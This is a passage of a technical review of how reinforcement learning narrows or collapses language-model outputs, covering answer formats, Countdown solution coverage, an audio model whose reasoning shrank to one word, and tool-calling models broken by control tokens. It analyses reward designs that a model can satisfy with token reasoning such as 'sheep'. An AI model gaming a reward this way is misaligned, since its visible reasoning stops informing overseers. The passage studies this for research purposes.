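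### The KL penalty and the training method

Runs with KL penalty coefficients of 0 and 0.001 behaved similarly. At 0.01, the 150M model trained on all three datasets still answered mostly in the TinyGSM format but kept some prose answers. Its accuracy was about the same as with the smaller coefficients, and its success rate over 64 attempts no longer fell.

The same coefficient did not preserve the other formats under GRPO. Zhao and colleagues think this is because their PPO code subtracts the penalty from the reward, token by token, while their GRPO code adds it to the loss. GRPO was also less stable. In one run, the model was moving toward prose but then abruptly switched to TinyGSM. Accuracy fell during the switch and recovered afterwards.

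They also tried expert iteration, which repeatedly samples 64 answers per question, keeps the distinct correct ones, and runs SFT on them. Each round restarted from the original model, so changes could not build up as they do in PPO. The shift toward one format was mild, but the models also improved less. A model pretrained on eight copies of TinyGSM stayed below 45% accuracy after three rounds, compared with almost 60% under PPO.

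Outputs also narrowed within the surviving format. A 150M model pretrained only on TinyGSM initially used two styles of quotation mark around the comment that opens each function, and PPO reduced these to one. The choice of mark doesn't affect what the program computes, so this looks like the drift between equally rewarded options that Dang and colleagues proved for a bandit. However, the surviving style could also have accompanied better code in the pretraining data.

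### Tracing a format to its source

Zhao and colleagues could link each format to a dataset because they had chosen the pretraining data. They could also change the amount of one dataset and see whether reinforcement learning favored a different format, as it did when they doubled OpenMathInstruct1. Researchers can't do this with most released models. For example, the developers of Qwen, the family used in much of this research, have not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in its pretraining data.

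Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews three competing explanations for the gain from random rewards. RL may have amplified an existing tendency to reason in code, the model may have memorised test questions, or it may have been strong enough to benefit even from random rewards. There is direct evidence of memorisation. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, the model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. But the studies used different prompts, models and clipping, and the question remains open.

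In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo-3-7B, a base model that is easier to investigate because its developers published its training data and intermediate checkpoints. In the data for mid-training, a late phase of pretraining, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples open with the word "Okay". They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of this data and repeated mid-training on the edited sample. When they started each response with a full stop, a blank line and "Chicken", the resulting model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited sample.

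The model kept the old association after the edit. Responses that the researchers started with "Okay" still scored 38.3%, perhaps because the model had learned the association before mid-training. However, the probability that the model would start with "Okay" on its own fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. The data had therefore affected how likely the model was to use an opening separately from what it could do after that opening.

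### Where a response loses its variety

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) found a similar separation in what RL changes. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, including ones the model never writes. They grouped the solutions by their first number and operation. For example, all solutions that make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 and start with "4 ×" form one group. Their 150 test problems had 379 such groups.

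The study trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B using PPO with no KL penalty and also examined public checkpoints from a GRPO run on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Neither run had an SFT stage for the task. Coverage in the table is the average share of a problem's valid solutions that appeared in 320 attempts.

| | PPO, step 50 | PPO, step 275 | GRPO, step 25 | GRPO, step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
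| Accuracy on one attempt | 5.1% | 28.5% | 12.1% | 42.9% |
| Solved at least once in 256 attempts | 59.6% | 38.5% | 75.0% | 62.1% |
| Coverage | 33.7% | 11.1% | 46.7% | 26.8% |

Zhou and Li say PPO's accuracy rose more than fiftyfold between steps 50 and 275, but by their figures the gain was less than sixfold. The larger number fits a start at step 25. They measure the loss of coverage from step 50 because the untrained model rarely produced a valid answer format. The untrained model's coverage was only 9.7%, so PPO first widened the range of solutions and then narrowed it to about where it had begun. Forgetting hard problems doesn't fully explain the narrowing, because coverage also fell from 56.4% to 28.6% on the 58 problems that the model solved at both step 50 and step 275.

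To locate the change, they took 1,530 valid solutions written by the program and measured how probable each token was at steps 25 and 275 of the PPO run. The average log-probability per token fell by 4.50 before the first arithmetic operator, making a token about 90 times less likely, and by 0.28 after it, a factor of 1.3. In the GRPO run, it fell by 8.08 before the operator and 0.71 after. The per-token drop was thus 16 times larger before the operator under PPO and 11 times larger under GRPO, but the contrast is smaller over a whole solution because few tokens come before the operator. The PPO policy lost 8.5 units of log-probability before the operator and 3.1 after it, so about three-quarters of the total drop came before the operator. Some of that part may reflect wording, if the policy had stopped introducing calculations the way the program's text does.

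A second test avoids much of this difficulty. Zhou and Li started the response with a few words, a number and an operator, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let the model finish it. At step 275 of the PPO run, the model completed a valid solution in the chosen group 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without the supplied start. At step 50, it had succeeded from the same starts only 11.3% of the time. Training had made the model better at finishing these solutions but less likely to begin them.

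Some solutions were harder to bring back. Supplying the start of a solution succeeded 53% of the time for 28 groups that the model had used at step 50 but not in 320 attempts at step 275. In a broader set of 276 unused groups, it succeeded 9% of the time. Asking the late model for a different method raised coverage by only 1.4 points. Averaging the weights of its later layers with those from step 50 raised coverage by 4.1 points without reducing accuracy.

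### Whether the opening also sets the format

The Countdown runs don't test which format a model chooses, because each run rewarded a single required layout. Compliance with that layout rose slightly as coverage fell. In the GRPO run, the prompt also supplied the tag that opens the reasoning.

The formats in *Echo Chamber*, by contrast, diverge almost at once. A TinyGSM answer begins with a function definition, and the OpenMathInstruct1 example that Zhao and colleagues give begins with a statement that Python will be used. Once the model has written those words, the rest of the format follows nearly automatically. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how much RL changed the model at each token position, but Wang, Dravid and colleagues did, in RL-only runs from the base models Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B. Given the same preceding text, the original and trained models differed most at the first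 two tokens and only slightly afterwards. In Olmo, RL raised the probability of the "Okay" opening from 0.14 to 0.65.

That opening also changed the style of the rest of the response. Phrases about checking the work appeared in 97% of Olmo's responses that began with "Okay" and 5% of those that began with "To", while "Answer" led to a short answer line. Starting the base model's responses with "Okay", without RL, raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of its RL-trained version. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) similarly reports that, in a model already trained to reason, forcing a response to begin with "Okay" or "Alright" made the reasoning longer than forcing "To" or "First".

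RL can narrow a model's choice of first word even when that choice hardly affects correctness. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) found that the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave its most likely first word on GSM8K a probability of 65% and its twentieth most likely 0.0013%, but responses beginning with them were right 87.7% and 85.4% of the time, respectively. GRPO concentrated probability further on the most common first word, because it receives the most credit. When Kim and No divided each group's rollouts evenly among several first words, average accuracy after GRPO on four harder benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 43.8%.

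So the opening is probably where a model chooses between formats that begin differently, but it can't be the whole explanation. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that inserting an RL-trained model's choices at selected points throughout a base model's response recovered most of the accuracy gain and kept more variety than the RL model had. Some format requirements also apply only at the end of a response, such as putting the final answer in a box, which the model stopped doing in Yu and colleagues' failed run.

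### Supervised examples before reinforcement learning

*Echo Chamber* provides only indirect evidence about the effect of a warm-start. Its pretraining data included the question-and-answer data, so the models had already learned usable answer formats when RL began. The study does not compare matching runs with and without a separate SFT stage.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) makes that comparison with a 1B model, but measures accuracy rather than formats. Starting from early pretraining checkpoints, RL-only training with a format reward often matched SFT followed by RL on GSM8K. However, when SFT used about 23 correct solutions per problem, SFT alone beat RL-only training at solving a problem at least once in 8 or 32 attempts, and SFT followed by RL had the best single-attempt accuracy.

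Zhou and Li also found that coverage rose with the number of solutions per problem in the SFT data. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the starting model of the GRPO run, on one, four or eight solutions to each Countdown problem. Coverage was 47.1%, 70.9% and 76.6%, respectively, compared with 26.8% after GRPO. The SFT models were less accurate on a single attempt, at 12.0%, 33.3% and 29.3%, compared with 42.9% for GRPO.

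Zhou and Li then used the four-solution model as a warm-start and ran GRPO for 500 steps. Over the last 100 steps, entropy averaged 0.085, roughly that of a 98-to-2 choice between two tokens. They do not report coverage for this run, but the low entropy suggests that RL narrowed the model's responses despite the varied warm-start.

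## An audio model whose reasoning shrank to two words

In the Countdown runs, the models kept to the required layout while their solutions became less varied. An audio model also kept the layout but dropped nearly all the reasoning inside it. In *Escape the Language Prior*, Xiao, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-Omni-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about recordings, with a reward for the right answer and for putting the reasoning between a pair of tags. Over 996 steps of GRPO, the reward for correct answers climbed to 0.8336, while the reasoning between the tags fell from an average of 62.6 words to 1.75.

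The starting model is instruction-tuned. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), its developers had already trained it with SFT, distillation from larger models, and RL that included rewards for following instructions. The new run is RL-only in the sense that no SFT stage for audio reasoning came before it. The developers also released Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, a separate version that writes long reasoning before it answers.

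### From a description of the sound to "sheep"

Xiao and colleagues print three responses from the GRPO run. In the earliest, the model describes crowing and clucking, notes that nothing sounds like a parrot, horse or duck, and chooses the rooster. A later response begins with "chicken" and continues with circular text about chicken calls matching chicken patterns. At step 996, the reasoning and the answer are both "sheep". By then, every completion logged from one of the parallel training processes had at most three words of reasoning.

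The model could write reasoning between tags before this training, and the run removed that behavior. The trained model probably also failed to follow its prompt. *Audio-DeepThinker* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) prompted the same model to write "your detailed reasoning process" between the tags. If Xiao and colleagues used similar wording, "sheep" has the requested structure but lacks the detailed reasoning. Some tool-calling models break the required syntax when they collapse, but this model kept it.

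Xiao and colleagues were testing their own method, Modality-Aware Policy Optimization (MAPO), which they designed for a different problem: audio models pay less attention to the recording as their reasoning gets longer. For each token, MAPO compares the entropy of a text-only model with that of the policy, which also receives the audio:

$$\Delta h_t = H(\text{text only}) - H(\text{text and audio}).$$

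A large difference suggests that the recording affects the choice of token, so MAPO gives that token a larger share of the GRPO update. It also penalizes low attention to the audio at nouns, verbs and other content words, more heavily towards the end of the response.

The table compares the two starting models. For Instruct, length means words of reasoning, while for Thinking it means tokens in the whole response.

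| Starting model | Training | Training accuracy | Average length at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | GRPO | 0.834 | 1.75 words |
| Instruct | MAPO | 0.842 | 53.7 words |
| Thinking | GRPO | 0.757 | 477 tokens |
| Thinking | MAPO without the attention penalty | 0.790 | 434 tokens |
| Thinking | MAPO, penalty weight 0.05 | 0.778 | 473 tokens |
| Thinking | MAPO, penalty weight 0.5 | 0.742 | 542 tokens |

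MAPO kept most of the Instruct model's words but did not make it more accurate on new questions. Its score on the MMAU test-mini benchmark fell from 76.5% to 75.9%, though the paper counts this among "negligible gains". Xiao and colleagues explain that the model's text was too generic for $\Delta h_t$ to pick out important tokens. The weights became nearly uniform, MAPO's extra term shrank to about 0.00004, and the method turned into ordinary GRPO. That may explain why accuracy did not improve, but it makes it harder to explain why 53.7 words of reasoning remained, since ordinary GRPO had left almost none. The extra term may have been larger early in training, or the two runs may have diverged by chance. The paper reports no repeat runs for the Instruct model.

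The Thinking model did not collapse under either method. Its average accuracy over four audio benchmarks rose from 70.2% to 71.0% with GRPO and to 73.2% with MAPO. The Instruct model averaged 71.7% before this training, so long reasoning was not a clear advantage at the start.

### Why short reasoning won

In its main experiments, the paper defines the reward as

$$r = 2\,r_{\text{answer}} + r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{consistency}}.$$

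The first term compares the answer with the correct one, and the second checks the response against the template. For the third, another language model checks whether the reasoning contradicts the answer or visibly breaks off. The appendix on the Instruct model describes the rewards as "primarily" checking the answer and the tags, so the consistency check may have played little part there. It would not have helped anyway, because a two-word response can pass it. If the recording is of a sheep, a response with "sheep" as both the reasoning and the answer is correct, has the tags and does not contradict itself, so it earns all four points, the same as a careful explanation. A long explanation has more opportunities to contradict itself or get cut off, so the consistency check could even favour short ones.

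A reward for correct answers can still encourage reasoning if reasoning improves the answers, but on these tasks it may not have. Before RL, Instruct scored higher than Thinking on MMAU (76.5% to 75.0%) and on MMAR, which is meant to require deeper reasoning (70.8% to 66.9%). Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* that existing audio models consistently did better with little or no reasoning. They attribute this to models reasoning about a transcript or caption instead of the sound, for example by calling a song sad because of its lyrics and overlooking the minor key.

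If extra words don't improve the answer, they only give the model more chances to misplace a tag or argue for the wrong option. Xiao and colleagues attribute the shrinkage partly to the risk of format errors and partly to the computation needed to generate text. The second reason is doubtful because their reward does not penalize length.

Even a small reward advantage can make short responses much more likely. Suppose that long responses make one more format error per hundred than short ones, which lowers their average reward by 0.01 points. With the paper's recommended KL coefficient of 0.002, the formula from the two-format example multiplies the odds of a short response by $e^{0.01/0.002}=e^5$, or about 148. Doubling the error gap raises the factor to about 22,000.

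The paper's version of GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens of each response, so with equal advantages, each token in a 12-token response gets ten times the weight of each token in a 120-token response. This makes no difference on average if short and long responses earn the same reward, because the extra weight also strengthens the push away from short wrong answers. But once short responses earn slightly more reward, the averaging magnifies the effect of that difference.

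The starting model affects which responses GRPO can compare. Instruct already tended to be brief, so its groups of eight rollouts probably included some very short reasoning early on. A two-word attempt from Thinking would be much rarer. Xiao and colleagues don't report the initial distribution of reasoning lengths, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

The same limitation makes the collapse hard to reverse. When only 1% of rollouts contain long reasoning, about 8% of groups of eight include at least one. That rollout also receives no more reward than a short correct one, so the update does not favour it.

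### Measurements that would reveal the loss

The reward here depends only on accuracy and the use of tags, so it is the same whether a model writes two words or two hundred. The rising reward curve accurately reflected the answers but contained no information about the reasoning. The collapsed run looks better on that curve than every Thinking run in the table, though the runs differed in length and perhaps in data.

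A format-compliance rate has the same problem, since it repeats the test that the model was trained to pass. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) would classify this as an "incidental" failure of measurement, meaning that an available check would have detected the problem but nobody was running it. Here the check is a word count, and Xiao and colleagues found the collapse by plotting it.

Word count is only a first warning sign, because a short explanation may be good and a long one may be padding. *AudSemThinker* (2025) describes an audio model trained with a reward for keeping its reasoning near a target of 25 words. Such a reward would discourage reasoning as short as "sheep" but not the circular text about chickens.

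Measures of input dependence can miss the problem too. Wang and colleagues saw reasoning get shorter during agent training in all eight environments they examined, and they treat this as a sign of template collapse. But "sheep" depends on the input, because the model would presumably write something else for a recording of a horse. The output is closer to what they call compressed reasoning, which varies little for a given input but differs between inputs, so their prompt-matching test could succeed using that one word.

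What the word lacks is information beyond the answer. For a fixed question, let $X$ be the recording, $Z$ the reasoning and $A$ the answer. The chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(X;Z,A)=I(X;A)+I(X;Z\mid A).$$

The last term measures how much the reasoning adds about the recording once the answer is known. If $Z$ only repeats $A$, the term is zero, no matter how accurate the model is. On a question with four options, reasoning that only repeats the answer can carry at most two bits about the recording, while a description of crowing, clucking and background noise can carry far more.

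Xiao and colleagues also removed the audio and tested their trained Thinking models on MMAU questions that the original model answered incorrectly without sound. Accuracy fell from 67% to 12% for the MAPO model and from 60% to 20% for the GRPO model. These drops show that the answers depend on the recording. They don't show that the reasoning is any good, because a model that recognizes a sheep in the recording and writes "sheep" twice would also pass this test.

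In a more direct test of the reasoning text, they gave the original Thinking model the first part of one of its own responses and let it continue with or without the recording. When the model was given a quarter of the response, removing the audio lowered accuracy by 17 points. With half, it lowered accuracy by 6, so the written reasoning had captured some of the useful information in the sound.

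Researchers could test whether instructions still affect the collapsed model's reasoning length by giving it the same question with requests for no reasoning, one sentence or a detailed explanation. One word in every case would mean that they don't. A broader instruction-following test would also help. On the audio instruction-following part of the MMAU-Pro benchmark, Thinking rose from 62.1% to 95.4% after MAPO. Instruct started at 89.7%, but the paper doesn't report its score after GRPO.

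### The same model with a reward for content

He et al. also started from Qwen3-Omni-Instruct and used RL with no SFT stage for reasoning, but some of their rewards depended on what the model wrote between the tags. They measured accuracy on MMAR and used a rubric to score the logic and completeness of the reasoning.

| Reward | Accuracy | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 70.1% | no reasoning produced |
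| Answer and tags | 70.5% | 49.2% |
| Plus consistency and an earlier method's reward for when and how to think | 71.7% | 57.4% |
| Plus consistency and similarity to a reference explanation | 73.1% | 64.3% |

For the last row, the language model DeepSeek V3.1 wrote a reference explanation for each question. Half of the similarity score came from another language model, which compared the audio model's reasoning with the reference, and half from a numerical measure of how close the two texts were in meaning. The audio model received this score as a reward only when its answer was correct. "Sheep" would therefore earn less than an explanation that covered the same evidence as the reference.

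Even rewarding only answers and tags produced reasoning that scored 49.2%. He and colleagues don't report the length of this reasoning, but that score would be surprising for one-word explanations. The collapse was therefore probably not inevitable for this starting model and kind of reward. Their algorithm also differed from ordinary GRPO by normalising each reward separately before adding them, and they didn't test whether this mattered.

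After a second stage of RL on harder questions, Instruct reached 74.0% accuracy and a reasoning score of 65.3%. Thinking, trained the same way, reached 70.0% and 62.1%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that MAPO cannot create complex reasoning in an instruction-tuned model optimised for brevity. Results from He and colleagues suggest that this limit is specific to MAPO and its reward, and that RL with a different reward can create such reasoning.

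But the method still relies on example reasoning, because the model was rewarded for producing explanations that resembled the references, even though it had no SFT on them. DeepSeek V3.1 also had the correct answer when it wrote those references. In one example, it wrote that the description of the audio gives no direct evidence of footsteps, then arrived at footsteps by eliminating the other options. Training on such references can restore detailed explanations, but it doesn't ensure that they describe how the model reached its answer.

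### Shrinkage after a supervised start

SFT on reasoning examples does not always prevent the shrinkage. Tian and colleagues warm-started Step-Audio-R1 this way, then compared RL with and without a reward for including reasoning. Without that reward, reasoning fell from about 3,000 tokens to fewer than 1,500 by iteration 60. When it made up 20% of the total reward on audio questions, reasoning stayed between 2,300 and 2,800 tokens. Both runs reached average rewards of roughly 0.75 to 0.80, so the difference in length was again hard to see from the reward curve. MMAU accuracy was 76.5% without the extra reward and 77.7% with it.

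Checking only whether reasoning was present worked in this case, although a single word might have passed the check. This is possibly because the SFT data contained both examples with full reasoning and examples with an empty reasoning section. If the model mostly produced either a long explanation or none, rewarding presence would favour the long one. Qwen3-Omni-Instruct, by contrast, could shorten its reasoning gradually and keep receiving the format reward.

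The contrast between Instruct and Thinking is therefore better evidence that the initial policy matters than that SFT is necessary. Both models had been through extensive post-training, and they differ in more than one supervised stage. A direct test would be to give Qwen3-Omni-Instruct a short warm-start on audio reasoning and then repeat the same GRPO run. The test would also need to include the collapsed model's accuracy on new questions. Xiao and colleagues omit this figure, so it is unclear whether losing the reasoning made the answers worse.

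## Tool-calling models whose control tokens break the format

The audio model earned full reward with only two words of reasoning, but RL can also drive a tool-calling model to outputs that are just as short and earn nothing. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to call software functions. With RL alone, both ended with scores near zero. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct came to open a tool call and immediately end its turn. The researchers attribute this to a surge in the probability of a few special symbols and argue that the model could still use tools. SFT before RL prevented the collapse in this model but not in the other.

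Those symbols are control tokens, which Qwen's documentation distinguishes from the regular tokens that represent human language. One control token marks the start of each turn and another marks the end. According to Qwen, most software stops generating at the end-of-turn token. To call a tool, the model writes an opening marker, the function's name and arguments in JSON, a structured format, and a closing marker. A program then runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. A misplaced control token can therefore do more damage than a badly chosen word. For example, if the end-of-turn token comes straight after the opening marker, the turn ends and the program has no function to run.

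### The tasks and the reward

The training tasks came from version 3 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which simulates systems such as file stores and travel-booking sites. In one task, the user books a flight and then asks for a social media post about it without supplying a password. The model should ask for the password before calling any function. Other tasks leave out a function the model needs, and some bury the request in a long context. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) points out that a model can score almost perfectly in one of BFCL's simpler categories and still fail the multi-turn ones.

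Hao, Jin and colleagues trained on 300 tasks: 100 ordinary ones, 100 with a missing function and 100 with a missing parameter. They tested on the remaining tasks and on long-context tasks, which they had left out of training. The reward was 1 if both the final state of the simulated system and the sequence of calls passed a check, and 0 otherwise.

GRPO ran for 300 steps with batches of 60, up to 30 turns per rollout and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The KL coefficient was 0.0001, a tenth of the value in *DeepSeek-R1*. Each task apparently had eight rollouts, since two variants described below split them seven to one and six to two.

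This reward gives a weak model little to learn from. Qwen2.5 initially solved 3.5% of the test tasks. If every training task had the same 3.5% chance of success, only about a quarter of the groups of eight rollouts would contain a success, and the rest would provide no signal. *Agentic Reasoning and Tool Integration for LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward for GRPO on BFCL tasks that gives partial credit for correct calls and a small bonus for structure. A rollout with two of three calls right earns 0.33 for the calls alone. Under the all-or-nothing reward, it earns zero, the same as an empty call, so GRPO cannot reinforce well-formed failures over malformed ones.

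### From a tool call to an empty turn

Hao, Jin and colleagues sorted the model's outputs into four types.

| Type | Typical output |
|---|---|
| Healthy tool call | opening marker, function name and arguments, closing marker, end of turn |
| Healthy response | ordinary prose, end of turn |
| Polluted | ordinary prose, opening marker, end of turn |
| Collapsed | opening marker, end of turn |

Early in the RL-only run, Qwen2.5 kept tool calls separate from prose. Then stray markers appeared in the prose, and eventually the model wrote almost nothing except the two-token output in the last row. Reward dropped suddenly, while the KL divergence spiked and stayed high.

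The drop could be sudden even if the pollution grew gradually, because one broken output can ruin a whole task. If a task takes ten outputs and each has an independent 5% chance of pollution, about 60% of rollouts would have no polluted outputs. At a 20% chance, only about 11% would.

Unlike the audio model's "sheep", which was a good way to earn reward, the collapsed model's empty calls look more like a side effect of unstable updates. The paper's appendix suggests that the model ends the interaction early to maximise reward or avoid penalties, but the reward contains no penalties and an empty call earns no reward. GRPO also makes empty calls less likely in any group with a success. Once all eight rollouts are empty, their advantages are zero and only the very weak KL penalty can pull the model back.

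The evidence for a probability spike is also indirect. The published curves show how often each type of output appears during training. They don't show the probability of a control token at a fixed point in a conversation, which is what Zhou and Li measured for tokens in Countdown solutions. A collapsed output contains only control tokens, so these tokens would become more frequent whatever caused the collapse. The polluted outputs are better evidence because they appeared before the collapse.

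### The collapsed model in a different format

Hao, Jin and colleagues used ACEBench, a second tool-use benchmark, with tools the model had not seen in training, to find out whether the model had lost its skill. They ran the benchmark once in Qwen's usual format, which the model had used during RL, and once in ACEBench's own format.

The RL-only model scored 0 in Qwen's format, compared with 31.6 for the untrained model. In ACEBench's format, it scored 24.75, compared with 26.0 for the untrained model. This is the paper's best evidence that a general loss of tool-use skill didn't cause the zero, because the model could evidently still choose functions and fill in their arguments.

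However, this test covers only part of the claim. It can't show whether multi-turn skill survived, because the untrained model already scored 0 in the unfamiliar format on ACEBench's multi-turn tasks, the ones most like BFCL. The trained model also did slightly worse than the untrained one, so there is no sign that RL had taught it something that the broken format was hiding. A more direct test would stay in Qwen's format and either supply the first few characters after the opening marker or block the end-of-turn token at that point. If the model then completed good calls, the faulty tokens would be the main obstacle.

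### Why control tokens might spread

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Control tokens recur in every task, but that alone wouldn't make them more probable, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. But suppose the one successful rollout in a group of eight contains six tool calls, while the seven failures average three. The success has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38, so the opening marker receives a net push of about $2.65\times6-0.38\times21=+7.9$. Because the model uses the same weights in every context, this could also make the marker more likely where prose belongs. Hao, Jin and colleagues don't test this possible route to pollution.

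In *ParaVT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed control tokens from the reinforcement learning update for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model that they had warm-started to inspect videos with a cropping tool. After 11 steps, the format reward was 0.11, slightly below the baseline of 0.13. This suggests that direct reinforcement of control tokens is not the whole problem, although the test was short and the format was poor to begin with. Updates to other tokens can still change how the model uses markers.

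A second experiment in *ParaVT* suggests that inherited control tokens are hard to displace. Yang and colleagues repeated the warm-start with a multi-token tag in place of the model's native single-token opening marker. During RL, the model used the native marker in 5.4% of rollouts and the new tag in only 1.8%.

*ResT* (2025) reports more stable training when it gives extra weight to tokens the model already predicts with high confidence, such as format tags and tool names. Its reward also checks structure, so the extra weight falls on tokens that the reward evaluates. Reinforcing control tokens may be harmful mainly when the reward can't distinguish good structure from bad. For search agents, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) attributes collapse to a different mechanism, which it calls lazy likelihood displacement.

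### Supervision before, during and between RL updates

Hao, Jin and colleagues compared several ways of adding correct examples. The simplest was a warm-start on BFCL solutions. Another replaced one of the eight rollouts with a correct solution. A third gave the model hints for two of the eight rollouts, then removed the hints before computing the update.

The last two methods alternated RL with SFT, starting with RL, so the SFT wasn't a warm-start. After each block of RL steps, they ran SFT on correct solutions to the tasks where every rollout had failed. GRPO learns nothing from these tasks. The RL blocks for Qwen2.5 lasted 50, 100 and 150 steps.

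The final method added written reflections to the SFT data. GPT-5 mini, a stronger model, read the interaction alongside the correct calls and explained what had gone wrong. In the social media example, the model had guessed the username "user" and the password "pass", and GPT-5 mini wrote that it should have asked for them.

The table gives average scores in percent at the end of training. The first three score columns are for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the last is for Qwen3-1.7B.

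| Method | BFCL | ACEBench, Qwen's format | ACEBench, its own format | BFCL, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 | 12.5 |
| SFT only | 16.75 | 24.1 | 0 | 20.0 |
| RL-only | 0 | 0 | 24.75 | 1.5 |
| SFT, then RL | 17.25 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct solution among the rollouts | 1.5 | 23.2 | 25.75 | 0 |
| Hints during sampling | 0 | 0 | 22.5 | 0.75 |
| Interleaved SFT and RL | 20.0 | 21.6 | 8.75 | 23.25 |
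| Interleaved, with reflections | 25.75 | 25.8 | 12.0 | 19.5 |

The reported rise from 3.50 to 25.75 is correct, but it compares the reflection method with the untrained model. Compared with SFT alone, the gain is 9 points. (The category scores printed for SFT alone don't average 16.75, but adding the printed gains to the untrained model's scores gives four figures that do.)

The reflections may not account for all of that gain. GPT-5 mini was also prompted to invent three to five similar scenarios with correct tool calls, which added training examples as well as explanations. No comparison used the same number of new examples without reflections. On Qwen3, adding reflections lowered the score from 23.25 to 19.5, slightly below SFT alone.

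For Qwen2.5, the warm-start prevented the collapse. A warm-start on ToolACE, a separate tool-use dataset, led to the same final score of 17.25, which suggests that learning to write well-formed calls mattered more than seeing BFCL tasks. But RL then added only half a point over SFT alone. *RC-GRPO* (2026) gives 200 tasks for each BFCL category, so about 100 per category would remain for testing, or 400 in total, and half a point on 400 tasks is two extra successes.

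Both methods that altered the rollouts failed on BFCL. Their KL divergence was much higher than in ordinary RL, and Hao, Jin and colleagues suspect that training on responses the model would not have produced on its own destabilised it. They also suggest that multi-turn training needs larger learning rates than RL normally uses, because SFT and the interleaved method worked better at $10^{-5}$ than at $10^{-6}$. That comparison seems to concern mainly the supervised updates, so it is weak evidence on whether a different RL rate would have prevented the collapse.

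### The cost in unfamiliar formats

On ACEBench, the SFT-only and RL-only models each fail in a different tool-call format. The RL-only model scores 0 in Qwen's format and almost matches the untrained model in the other. The SFT-only model scores 24.1 in Qwen's format and 0 in the other, probably because it keeps writing calls the way its training examples did, even when the prompt asks for a different format. If so, SFT has made the model depend less on instructions. The RL-only model can still switch formats, but its calls in Qwen's format are broken.

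Interleaving reduces this trade-off. With reflections, the model scores 12.0 in the unfamiliar format, better than 0 but less than half the untrained model's score. No method beats the untrained model's average in either format, and every improvement on BFCL came with some loss on new tools.

The ordinary warm-start stopped the visible collapse, but RL still made the model much worse at using unfamiliar tools. A stable BFCL curve would not reveal this loss, since RL raised the BFCL score by half a point. On ACEBench, the model scored only 6.5 after RL, even in Qwen's format, compared with 24.1 after SFT alone.

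### Qwen3 and the empty reasoning block

Qwen3-1.7B can answer with or without a section of reasoning. An empty reasoning block in the prompt switches the reasoning off. Hao, Jin and colleagues used this block during RL but not in their SFT examples, which went straight to the tool call. They attribute the collapse after SFT to this mismatch, citing a comparison of training rewards with and without the thinking tokens. *RC-GRPO* avoids such a mismatch by enforcing one message format in all its training stages.

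The mismatch may have contributed, but it can't explain all the Qwen3 results. RL-only training also reduced the score from 12.5 to 1.5, and that run had no SFT data to conflict with the prompt. The interleaved runs presumably used SFT examples in the same format as the warm-start, yet one of them reached 23.25.

There may have been a second mismatch within RL. Hao, Jin and colleagues say they removed the empty block during gradient updates. If they removed it from the context, rather than only excluding it from the loss, the model generated its rollouts after one prompt but was trained on them as if they had followed another. That could affect every Qwen3 run, with or without SFT. The hint method has the same mismatch by design.

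A simpler explanation for why interleaving worked is that its RL blocks were short. Qwen3's blocks lasted 50, 50 and 100 steps, while the SFT-then-RL run continued for 300. That longer run did better than RL alone at first, but later collapsed to a final score of 0. Interleaving may have repaired the format before each collapse could develop. Stopping the SFT-then-RL run early, or running it for the same number of steps as the interleaved run, would help test this.

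Other tool-calling experiments show that RL doesn't always need a warm-start. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with no SFT stage. The share of BFCL tasks solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 26.4% to 30.2% for the 4B model and from 37.8% to 45.0% for the 8B model. The learning rate was again $10^{-6}$, but the models were larger, each task had 16 rollouts, the KL coefficient was ten times higher, and the training tasks came from a different collection. Any of these differences could have prevented a collapse.

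*ParaVT* reports that the model's format deteriorated during RL despite a warm-start on 97,000 examples. Before RL, 47.4% of sampled responses contained a complete, readable tool call. After nine steps of GRPO, only 18.2% did, though this figure comes from just 56 responses. Yang and colleagues then rewarded closed tags, penalised unclosed reasoning and varied how much of the video the model saw at first, so that the tool was sometimes worth using. By step 19, the share had risen to 52.6%. When they applied this modified RL without the warm-start, accuracy on six video tests was at most 1.8 points lower.

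## Llama models that produced too little to grade

The tool-calling model rarely solved a task, so most of its groups of rollouts probably gave it no training signal. A model with an even lower success rate may never start learning. This happened in January 2025 to a Llama model playing a card game, because the scorer could not find an answer in its output. A second Llama model produced gradable diagrams of business processes after RL, but it settled on poor ones. The lack of a training signal explains the first failure much better than the second.

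### How often a group contains a signal

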